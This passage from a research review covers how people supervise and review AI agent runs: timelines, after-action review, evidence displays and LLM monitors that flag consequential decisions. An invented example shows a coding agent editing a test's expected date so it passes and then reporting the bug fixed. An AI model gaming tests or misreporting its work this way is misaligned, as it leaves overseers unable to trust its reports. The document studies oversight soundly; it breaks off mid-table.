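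Nine students each supervised four simulated aircraft for 35 minutes. They had to leave six times, for about two minutes each time, to look up places on an online map in another room. Some of the decisions waiting for them when they returned depended on what they had missed. In one case, a danger zone lay across an aircraft's route, and going around it to the north or south would avoid the immediate threat. The northern route was better because the zone had been moving south during the interruption, which the students could not tell from the current map alone.

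Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. On complex decisions, people with the still images tended to recover fastest, probably because they could jump between events without watching what happened in between. Neither version made complex decisions significantly more accurate. Scott and colleagues call the improvement on simple decisions significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is above even their lenient threshold of 0.1. The experiment divided only nine people among three displays, so it could show little more than tendencies.

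Several students in Scott and colleagues' study found the timeline cluttered. Before changing a route, they looked mainly at the symbols for targets and threats, which bore directly on their mission. They used the symbols for aircraft status only to complete the experimenters' report of missed events. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events related to the supervisor's goals. People also had trouble connecting past events with the current situation. The researchers suggest drawing the history on the live map, but warn that the effect is unclear.

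Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, later tested an interactive timeline for people in charge of a whole team. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, the timeline helped them recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. Interruptions are hard to prevent in this work because, as Sasangohar points out, they often bring information the supervisor needs, as when a superior calls.

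### Several agents at once

People who run several software agents have to catch up each time they switch between them. Four of the 16 participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment said they ran agents in parallel, and one described skipping from conversation to conversation to keep track.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this situation. It draws an office in which each agent has a desk, and agents working on the same task can form a team. Opening a desk shows the agent's task, files and activity. The supervisor can view the activity as a feed that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline of how long each part took, a log of the commands the agent ran or a detailed debugging record. The supervisor can also interrupt an agent with a message or rewrite its task.

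Zhao and colleagues tested how well people could understand a run by asking eight participants 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished runs. In one, an agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had refined the instructions for a model that answered medical questions. Each participant read one run in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for that type of agent. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, its use of time, the files it produced, the commands it ran and any faults.

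| Measure | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

The differences in time and accuracy were both significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.031), but one person's score of 50% accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. With AgentGUI, participants were significantly faster on two of the five kinds of question, those about time and those about files. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so the results suggest that layout alone can make a run easier to understand.

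The experiment did not test supervising several agents. Participants read about one agent at a time, after it had finished, and were told in the quiz where to look for the answers. A returning supervisor has to work out which questions to ask. Even in AgentGUI, answering all the questions about a single run would take about 22 minutes at the average speed. Someone with five agents could not do that for each one every time they came back, so they would also need a way to tell which agent to look at first.

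AgentGUI has an automated "manager" that could help with this. The manager is a language model that can inspect an agent that has stopped. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the record and the files, and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to work with comments. Zhao and colleagues tested it with small models that had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's chart. One round of comments raised the share of complete runs from 44% to 78% for the model that gained most, and from 92% to 98% for the largest model.

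The manager's comments may not explain all of the improvement, because no comparison group of unfinished agents was simply told to continue. The scoring program also checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right, so a supervisor who comes back to a desk marked as solved would still have to check the work.

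## Structured review after the action

A supervisor who comes back to a finished run has to decide what to check and how to judge it. The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s for a similar job, giving soldiers feedback after a training exercise. The procedure later spread to hospitals, fire services and transport, and researchers have adapted it for people who assess AI agents. It is also one way to run the debriefs that displaced transparency relies on.

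### The Army's procedure

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, describe how a session works. The leader gathers data on the exercise beforehand. The group then works through four questions:

1. **What was supposed to happen?** The leader restates the training objectives and the commander's intent, and sometimes the opposing commander's intent as well.
2. **What happened?** The leader asks open questions and draws out different points of view until the group agrees on an account.
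3. **Why did it happen?** The group discusses where its performance fell short.
4. **What should change?** The group suggests remedies and leaves with a plan for future training.

An after-action explanation can help with the second and third questions, but a supervisor can read one without comparing it with anything. The review makes people state the goal first and agree on the facts before they argue about causes.

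In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli make the same distinction between a review and a report. Participants in a debrief must work something out for themselves, so a session in which a coach simply tells people how to improve doesn't count. They must also discuss a specific event, aim to learn from it rather than pass judgement, and use a source besides their own memory, such as a colleague, an observer or a video.

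### Evidence from human teams

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, totaling 2,136 individuals or teams. On average, debriefs improved performance by d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Without three samples that had unusually large effects, the average was 0.54.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the d of 0.67 as a 25% improvement, which is easy to misread as a 25% rise in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 puts the average person who had a debrief ahead of about 75% of the comparison group, or 25 percentage points above the middle. Their other percentages fit the same conversion. On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the gain would be 6.7 points, or 11%.

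They also compared debriefs with different features:

| Type of debrief | Samples | Effect (d) | Effect without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an impartial facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact questions and procedure | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Specific goals, flexible procedure | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| With video or other electronic aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
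| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| About the team, measured by team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| About the team, measured by individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The outliers account for nearly all the apparent benefit of an exact procedure and most of the benefit of matching the measure of success to the subject of the debrief. Having a facilitator still looks useful without the outliers, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the overall gain may have other causes.

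In 2020, Keiser and Arthur published a larger meta-analysis of 61 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.79. Muñoz (2022) reports this alongside the earlier result, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Keiser and Arthur included several kinds of training outcome, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only performance. Keiser and Arthur found that fitting the review to an individual or a team and using an objective record of the performance both consistently helped, while the value of a facilitator depended on other features of the review. Their finding on objective records differs from that of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who saw no clear benefit from video.

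### Why the gains may not carry over to agents

In most of these studies, the people who discussed a performance were the ones who tried again. A soldier who sees that he moved too early can wait longer next time. But when a supervisor sees that an agent guessed a price, the agent may guess again unless someone changes its instructions or design.

A debrief succeeds if it improves the next performance, whereas a supervisor mostly needs to know when to rely on the agent. The supervisor has to infer the agent's aims from a record, while soldiers can remember their own. Reviewing an agent is also a form of evaluation, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli deliberately excluded because people who fear the consequences become defensive and share less.

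The gains seem most likely to carry over to the supervisor's own part in the run, such as a vague instruction or a skipped check, because the supervisor both reviews that work and can do it differently next time.

### AAR/AI

Mai and colleagues call their adaptation AAR/AI, short for "after-action review for AI". It is for someone who knows the agent's field but need not know how AI works, such as a test pilot deciding when to override an automated aircraft. A facilitator guides this person, the assessor, through seven steps. The first two explain the rules of the review and the agent's objectives. The assessor repeats the next four for each decision under review, then makes an overall judgement in the last.

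This invented run shows one cycle. A supervisor asks a coding agent to repair an invoicing program that fails one of its tests, the short checks that programmers write to catch errors. The test requires an invoice issued on 31 January and payable in one month to be due on 28 February, but the program gives 3 March. The agent reports that it has fixed the problem and that every test now passes. The facilitator opens the record at the point just before the agent first changed a file.

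| Step | What the facilitator asks | What the supervisor answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3. What was supposed to happen | What should the agent do next? | It should correct the way the program adds a month. |
| 4. What happened | (After showing the next few actions) What did it do? | It left the program alone and changed the date in the test to 3 March. |
| 5. Why it happened | Why do you think it did that? | It may have been trying to make the test pass, whatever the right date was. |
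| | (After showing the agent's explanation) And now? | The agent says the date in the test was wrong. But the company's payment terms give 28 February, so the explanation is mistaken. |
| 6. What to learn | Would you let the agent make this decision for you? Would you let it make decisions of this kind? What would you change? | No to both. It can edit the program, but it should ask before it edits a test. |

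During step 5, the supervisor also fills in a card with anything good, bad or interesting. In this case, the supervisor might write that the agent found the right test (good), changed it (bad) and never looked up the payment terms (interesting).

The agent's report was only partly true. Every test passed, but the program still gave the wrong due date. The supervisor caught the fault by saying what should happen and then comparing it with what the agent did. After several cycles, the supervisor might decide in step 7 to rely on the agent to find faults but not to judge whether a test is right. That decision is more useful than a single pass or fail, though one bad edit would be weak evidence for it.

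### The StarCraft studies

Mai and colleagues first tried AAR/AI on an agent that played a simplified game built in StarCraft II. Two players fight along two lanes, and each has a base in each lane. Every round, they choose which troops to add to which lane. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

Before each move, the agent predicted the results of its options two rounds ahead. The researchers showed part of this search as a tree diagram on paper. The current state of the game was at the top, followed by the agent's four highest-rated actions, the opponent's four best replies to the first of those actions, and the state the agent expected to result. The diagram repeated this pattern for the next round. Each entry included the agent's estimate of its value.

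Eleven students who knew this type of game but had taken no AI courses each reviewed eight decisions from a 22-round match. Many said the review questions kept their thinking organised. One found them unhelpful, believing that experience with such games was enough to understand the agent.

Even with the procedure, people read too much into the diagram. Several were sure they had identified the agent's long-term plan, but the diagram could not have shown one because the agent looked only two rounds ahead. A supervisor could easily make the same mistake with a language-model agent by taking its fluent account of one step as evidence of a plan for the whole run.

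*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) added a second study with 22 students and an interactive diagram. Some students saw only the agent's possible actions and their estimated values. The others also saw the replies and future states that the agent predicted. Both groups used AAR/AI.

Students with the fuller diagram made 48 remarks that drew on it, compared with 20 from the other group. They also reported nine flaws or points of confusion, while the other group reported four, all of which questioned the agent's strategy, such as why it had not spent its remaining money. Some students with the fuller diagram could point to a specific false prediction, such as the wrong number of troops. If an agent states what it expects before it acts, a reviewer can check whether it was wrong. The coding agent, for example, could have stated which date it expected the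 repaired program to give.

Among the 15 students who rated their workload, those with the fuller diagram reported less mental demand and effort but more frustration. Too few students gave ratings to tell whether the diagram caused these differences. Ten of the 21 students with usable screen recordings never changed which parts of the tree were visible, so the opening view was the only explanation they saw.

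### Finding an agent's faults

Neither study compared AAR/AI with another way of reviewing an agent. According to Oregon State University, success varied widely among reviewers who explored the agent however they liked. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, took this as a sign that they needed a structured process. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea with 65 people who had played similar games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI course.

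All participants watched the StarCraft agent lose a match and looked for problems in its reasoning at two decisions. The diagrams for these decisions contained ten known faults. In one, the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% if it added one marine and 0.1% if it added two. In another, it predicted two troops from a building that could produce only one per round. The faults had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests could hardly find them.

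Both groups predicted the agent's next action, described what it then did and studied the same diagram. The AAR/AI group also answered questions about why the agent had acted and what it should change. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The average results were:

| Measure | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
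| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision: share of reports that identified a fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The scores gave credit for both locating and describing a fault, so recall amounts to about 2.3 faults per person with AAR/AI and 0.8 without it. AAR/AI users found roughly one more fault for every four or five extra problems they reported. Someone would have to sort through those extra reports, although some that didn't identify a fault may have been reasonable objections to the agent's strategy.

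In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, average recall was about three times as high with AAR/AI as without it. They also write that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of one group and 40% of another find a fault, the odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3, which gives an odds ratio of 6, but people in the second group are only four times as likely to find it.

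#### What the extra faults cost

People using AAR/AI spent significantly longer on both decisions. They did not report significantly higher workload on any of the five scales from NASA's questionnaire, but 14 of the 65 people did not complete the questionnaire. Khanna and colleagues had expected a higher workload, and they call for further studies.

The AAR/AI group took longer, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the questions and how much from the extra time. The rule about finishing each row may also have helped by making people search more systematically. The comparison group had already made predictions and described what happened, so the results provide little evidence about the value of those steps.

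Labels may also have contributed. AAR/AI users whose labels named ideas from the game, AI or arithmetic tended to find more faults (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). For example, one person who used the label "number" had noticed that the map showed only six marines when it should have shown nine. Writing a label may have helped people see patterns, or the better reviewers may have written better labels.

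Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. They had limited time, but they had more reason to be suspicious than most supervisors do, because the researchers had told them that the agent would lose and asked them to look for problems.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. A supervisor who learns that an invoice had the wrong date may feel that the edited test was an obvious warning, and may check too little next time because they expect to spot such signs.

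Hindsight can also make a sensible decision look careless. Suppose an agent books a connection that passengers make 95% of the time, but the first flight is late and the traveller misses the connection. The booking may still have been reasonable. To judge it fairly, reviewers need to consider what the agent could have known when it made the booking, which requires a record of the information it had at the time.

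AAR/AI partly remedies this by asking people to predict each action before they see it. If they write the prediction down, they can't later misremember what they expected. Similarly, the cards let people say which decisions were good without relying on memory. One of the first 11 students thought this unnecessary because they felt "fairly confident" of remembering what had happened, but hindsight bias can distort a memory without reducing confidence in it.

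Dodge and colleagues also valued the predictions for leading people to explain the agent's behaviour to themselves. None of the StarCraft studies measured hindsight bias, and in Khanna and colleagues' experiment everyone knew the result of the match before predicting any moves. A supervisor reviewing a finished run usually knows the result too, but could write down what they expect when they delegate the task, or ask a colleague who doesn't know the result to make the predictions.

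### Attention to bad outcomes

Supervisors who review only failures can misjudge the cause. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, ten go wrong, and in eight of those ten it had estimated a missing figure. A supervisor who looked only at the failures might blame the estimates. But if the agent also estimated a figure in 72 of the 90 successful runs, the share is 80% in both groups, so the estimates do not explain the failures.

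Successful runs can also hide faults. Khanna and colleagues count a bad decision as a failure even if the agent later recovers from it, and they want assessors to be able to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. The aquarium agent could have guessed the right youth price, and a supervisor who reviewed only wrong answers would not have found out that it was guessing.

Designers of human debriefs recommend discussing successes as well as mistakes. The Army developed its review to help soldiers learn from their mistakes and achievements, according to Wharton Executive Education's *After-Action Reviews* (2021). AHRQ, a US health agency, advises leaders of medical teams in *Reviewing the Team's Performance* to ask what the team did well and what it could improve, and to avoid blaming individuals.

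AAR/AI's cards prompt assessors to record good decisions as well as bad ones. In the first StarCraft study, participants reviewed every third decision and the last one, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A supervisor could similarly review a few successful runs picked at random.

### Reviewer fatigue

Some participants in the StarCraft studies found AAR/AI's questions and cards repetitive and burdensome. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, one of the labels participants gave to supposed faults was "bored".

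The procedure is also slow. In the first study, eight cycles took about 50 minutes, or a little over six minutes each. At that rate, reviewing every step of a 60-step run would take more than six hours, which few supervisors could justify for a routine task.

Dodge and colleagues suggest letting people choose where to pause, as Penney and colleagues did with their StarCraft replays. People would then answer the questions only for decisions they thought important. They could still miss some important decisions, as most of the players in that study missed new bases.

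The review can also be less structured. Fixed questions spare people the effort of working out how to conduct the review, but experienced reviewers may need that help less. Dodge and colleagues point to a flowchart by Keiser and Arthur for choosing how much structure a review needs. They leave open whether AAR/AI is rigorous enough to investigate a catastrophic failure, which could take many hours, or quick enough to use while an agent is still acting.

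For routine runs, a supervisor could choose a few decisions to review and have the software add one or two at random. The random ones might reveal faults in steps that had seemed too ordinary to check.

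## Displaying a finished run so that errors can be found

Reviewing a few decisions from a run works only if the record shows what went wrong in them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this problem, each with twelve people. The aquarium task comes from the first study, in which people relied on Magentic-UI's ordinary log and live browser view.

Participants in that study also asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart and to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task. This count was lenient because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something different.

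Most of the recipe errors occurred because the agent did not scroll down to a section of appetizers, even though its heading was visible. A log lists what an agent did, so it has no entry for a section the agent never read. Many participants paid little attention to the log and instead looked at the final answer, investigating only if something seemed unlikely. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official site and said this somewhat defeated the point, but still trusted it.

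### Three summaries of the same run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The aquarium run might look like this in each (the wording is invented):

| Design | What it contains | The aquarium run |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, as boxes joined by arrows | Open ticket page → find daily prices → find pass prices → add up four visits → subtract → give the saving |
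| Citation | A short written justification, with underlined names and actions that open screenshots | "The total for four visits uses prices from the <u>ticket page</u>. The cost of the passes comes from the <u>membership page</u>." |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and a list of assumptions | Requirements: four visits (ticked); pass prices (ticked); youth ticket price (not ticked). Assumptions: the family lives outside Washington State; the youth price is an estimate; no guests will come |

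The flowchart follows the agent's process, the specification compares the outcome with the request, and the citation design does some of both. A designer can write the requirements before the run starts, because they follow from the request. Assumptions are harder to predict, since many depend on what the agent encounters during the run.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they were returning to a finished run. They decided whether its answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm. The full log stayed on the screen beside each summary. The results were as follows, with counts that follow from the published percentages:

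| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The flowchart and the specification differ by six judgements on wrong answers. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been more obvious. Extra time does not fully explain how the designs ranked, because people spent the least time on wrong answers with the citation design (294 seconds) and still did better than with the flowchart (427 seconds).

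### Why a reasonable process reassures people

The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a summary of the process mainly describes the method, and many errors lie in how the agent carried it out. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four and subtracting is the right way to work out the aquarium saving, whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. A supervisor who checks only the method will therefore approve both answers, and checking will make them more confident in the wrong one.

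Checking the agent's method does catch faults in it. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which was one of the criteria. A missing step is fairly easy to spot in a flowchart, but a step that the agent did badly looks the same as one it did well.

Evidence can reassure people in the same way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they had thought of, and several did not open all the screenshots behind a claim. *VArify* (2026), which presents a visual tool for checking answers about food science, cites a similar finding that even experts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust a language model's wrong output too much when it came with a helpful-looking picture.

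### Why people still want to see the process

Leaving out the process caused its own problems. People opened the original log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. One person said that the specification left the context "very torn apart". A checklist has no order, so it does not show which results depend on which. If the youth price is a guess, so are the total for four visits and the saving, but a reader of the checklist has to work that out.

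The citation design could also present steps in reverse, starting from the answer. One participant said that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, and that this is hard to see in reverse order.

On average, people liked the specification best and the full log least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, they put the full log first because of its detail, even though people had missed many errors with it in the first study.

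### Faster checking without more errors found

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the log to the relevant passage and highlighted it in the screenshot.

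Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary log. Half of the runs had ended in a wrong answer. Participants could use a web browser freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the d used for debriefs, slightly corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, when people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary log and 4.82 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 1.35, so d is 1.18 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.87, and the correction lowers it to 0.85.

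| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A negative g for time means that people were faster with the new interface. The intervals are wide because the sample was small. The gain in speed on errors that people found could be anywhere from zero to large, and the rise in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

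The last two rows need extra caution. Each covers only the judgements that turned out a certain way, so the two columns may compare different people and different tasks. The calculation also treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when they had the ordinary log. The new interface therefore didn't help people catch more errors overall, and with it they were more confident about the 11 they missed.

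Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. (The next section covers how often such claims are false.) One participant complained that a tick looks "100% confident". People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, when the error was somewhere else.

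Participants were free to use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

### HANSEL: evidence that people can use

Participants in the third study particularly liked the links to the websites the agent had used. A link has a weakness, though: it usually opens the page without the agent's search terms, filters and sorting. Zhang designed HANSEL to restore them. It works in four steps:

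1. It converts the agent's log into a standard list that gives, for each step, what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into a single page visit.
3. A language model reads the request, the answer and the list, and picks out the pages and passages on which the answer relied.
4. The program opens those pages in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the passages in red.

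In one example, a person asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park by mistake. The restored page shows the wrong town in the search box. The person can correct it there and get the right list, still filtered for students and sorted by price.

There is a strong case for showing less than the full log. Zhang and two co-authors collected 96 runs, which averaged about twelve steps and five pages each. Two researchers reviewed every step and judged that only about three steps and two pages per run mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL's language model found 86% of the pages they had marked, and 80% of the pages it chose were among them. Occasionally it presented its own reasoning as if it were text on a page.

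Fourteen people tested HANSEL against an ordinary display of the answer with source links. Both versions included the step-by-step log. Each person did eight tasks. The agent's answer was wrong in half of them, and participants had to submit the right answer rather than just judge the agent's. One task was about annual passes for the same family of four, this time at the Seattle Children's Museum, and the request said that they lived in Washington State.

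| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75% | 82% (difference not significant, p = 0.29) |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 61% (17 of 28) | 68% (19 of 28) |
| Time for correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort on correctly completed tasks (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were significant. People were faster because they could stop repeating the agent's work. In half of the tasks they completed correctly with HANSEL, they never opened another browser, compared with 2 of 42 with source links.

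The pattern resembles that of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, in which people checked faster and were more confident but were not clearly more accurate. Some of Zhang's participants used the pages as a starting point for their own check. Others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without asking whether those actions were right. People still trusted a reasonable process even though they could click on the evidence.

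### DiLLS: layers for several agents

A set of web pages is less useful for finding faults in how a group of agents divided the work. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this problem for Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator agent makes a plan and assigns jobs to other agents that browse the web, read files, write code or run it. The eight developers they interviewed described reading long logs, taking notes and rebuilding the plan themselves.

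The DiLLS display has three layers, named after the levels of activity theory, a framework for describing human work:

- **Activity:** a table of every plan the system tried, with the reason for each change of plan. For each action in a plan, it shows which agents took part and whether the action succeeded, failed or never started.
- **Action:** a list of the operations that made up one action, with a line on the result of each.
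- **Operation:** the original log for one operation.

A developer using DiLLS looks for problems in the activity layer, then clicks down to the log to confirm them. Some of the information in the upper layers does not appear in an ordinary log, so DiLLS prompts the agents during the run to report whether they are making progress and why a plan failed.

These reports can be useful even when they are mistaken. One developer saw that, after a change of plan, the agents found the same article as before and again failed to get the information they needed from it, yet the system recorded this as progress. She concluded that the system was ignoring what it had learned under the earlier plan, and suggested tracking progress across the whole run. She could see the mistake because the claim of progress and the actual result were side by side.

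Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose another with a chronological log. With DiLLS, they reported more failures on average (3.67 versus 2.25), higher confidence (4.50 versus 3.42 out of 5) and a lower workload. DiLLS helped most with poor plans and skipped actions, which a person can find only by comparing distant parts of a run.

Unlike the StarCraft study of after-action review, this experiment had no list of known faults, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. Sheng and colleagues point to greater agreement among the people who examined each run. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures found in a run were reported by all three people, compared with 20% with the log. But they may also have agreed because the display marked the same actions as failed for all of them. And the developers knew from the start that every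 run had gone wrong, which a supervisor returning to a finished run usually has to establish first.

### Picking out decisions that deserve a check

A run can also succeed by every visible measure and still contain a decision that the supervisor would have refused, as when the hypothetical coding agent made a test pass by changing the date in it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) uses a second language model as a monitor that looks for consequential decisions and gives the supervisor the evidence for each.

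The monitor can read an organised version of the record instead of the raw one. Ordinary software, with no language model, first divides the record into small pieces and keeps the source of each one. It then groups the pieces into "behaviours", each of which joins a demand, an action and a response, and arranges the behaviours by task. In the invoice example, a behaviour would join the request to repair the program, the edit to the test and the report that all tests pass, so the monitor could see that the edit did not do what the user had asked.

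Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors on three sets of 100 software cases:

- In one set, they deleted requirements from the task description. The monitor had to notice which important choices the program now made without instructions.
- In another, they changed five behaviours in each program without causing any existing test to fail. For instance, a program that scored answers by exact match might now score them by similarity of meaning.
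- The last set consisted of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that the user was about to question.

Organising the record usually helped. In the real sessions, all eight monitor models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often when the record was organised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 61% of sessions, up from 55% and the highest share for any model, so even the best monitors cited none of the right evidence in 39% of sessions. Longer sessions were harder. In the longest third, three of the models averaged 42% with the raw record and 53% with the organised one.

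On the altered programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. A supervisor could still receive a link to the right line and a wrong explanation of why it matters.

Sun and colleagues also added the review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on problems from real projects. In one task, a check of an online service passed only because it used saved responses instead of contacting the service. In another, a new method beat the old one after getting a larger search for good settings. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. Because the five cases were specifically chosen, they show that the review can work but not how often it would.

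Nobody has yet tested whether supervisors catch more errors with such a list. Given the results for ticks and highlighted pages, people may take a short list of flagged decisions as proof that everything else is fine.

### Choosing what to show

#### Outcome or process first

Where the display should start probably depends on the reader's job. Someone who has to accept or reject an answer can start from the requirements for that answer, because a guessed price is easy to notice when the requirement is a real one. A developer who has to repair the system needs to start from the plan, as DiLLS's users did. In both cases the display should lead from the overview to the exact step, since people who were given only one went looking for the other.

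#### Assumptions and who made them

Participants in the second study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. An agent's assumptions can be hard to guess. Magentic-UI assumed its user was a Washington resident for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, but a non-resident for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. It seems to have chosen whichever option took less work.

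*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes showing people an agent's criteria before it starts, and marking in the agent's report whether the user or the agent chose each one. For the aquarium run, the report would mark the four visits as the family's choice and the non-resident rates as the agent's, so the family would know to check the rates first.

Listing more assumptions does not always help. Pu and colleagues describe a designer with no coding background who thought the real gaps Sidecar pointed out in an algorithm were irrelevant, because she had deliberately left that kind of decision to the agent. A participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggested putting the most important assumptions first. An agent could also work out the result under each alternative, to show the family how much the saving changes at resident rates. A very short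 list does not prove safety either, and two participants took it as a sign that the display had left something out.

#### Things the agent looked for and did not find

One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the flowchart and citations made the result look more certain than it was. If the family reads "No youth price found", they know to look elsewhere, but if they read "The youth price on the site differs from the one in the total", they know to correct the sum.

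Software can easily mistake a source it could not read for one that does not support the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a cited paper supports a claim. The tool could retrieve only the first few pages of some paywalled papers, and it marked the claim "Not Supported" when it should have warned that it could not read the source.

A compact display may also leave out failed searches. HANSEL instructs its language model to omit abandoned plans and pages that blocked the agent. If the aquarium's own site had blocked the agent and it had turned to a reseller, the family would see only the reseller's page. HANSEL does expose the extreme case in which an agent gathers no evidence at all. When asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from its own knowledge, so HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show. A user is much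 more likely to notice an empty screen than a single missing page.

#### Links from claims to evidence

A link saves the most work when it leads to the passage that settles the question. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested this with eight people who checked a language model's answers about documents. The tool, BLIP, was designed to show only the passages needed for each answer, and people thought the amount of information was right 82% of the time. When they had no passages, or inadequate ones, they often went back to searching for keywords. One participant objected to a passage that looked like a search result and did not explain the answer. In the aquarium run, a link to the ticket page would work better with a note such as "adult price, used eight times," for two adults on four visits.

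Even a good link proves only that the source contains the claim. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for linking answers about research papers to evidence in them, warns that the interface may give misleading results if a paper makes claims without supporting them. Similarly, a reseller's page could match the agent's figure but be a year out of date.

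## Whether an agent's account matches what it did

The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were only as reliable as the agent's own claims. How far a supervisor should believe an account depends on who wrote it and what else could confirm it. Supervisors may see four kinds:

| Account | Who writes it | What it can leave out | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | The software around the agent, as each action happens | Reasons, and whether an action achieved its purpose | The files, accounts and services that the agent was meant to change |
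| Running commentary | The agent's model, during the run | Failed attempts, and the real cause of a choice | The log, once the action has happened |
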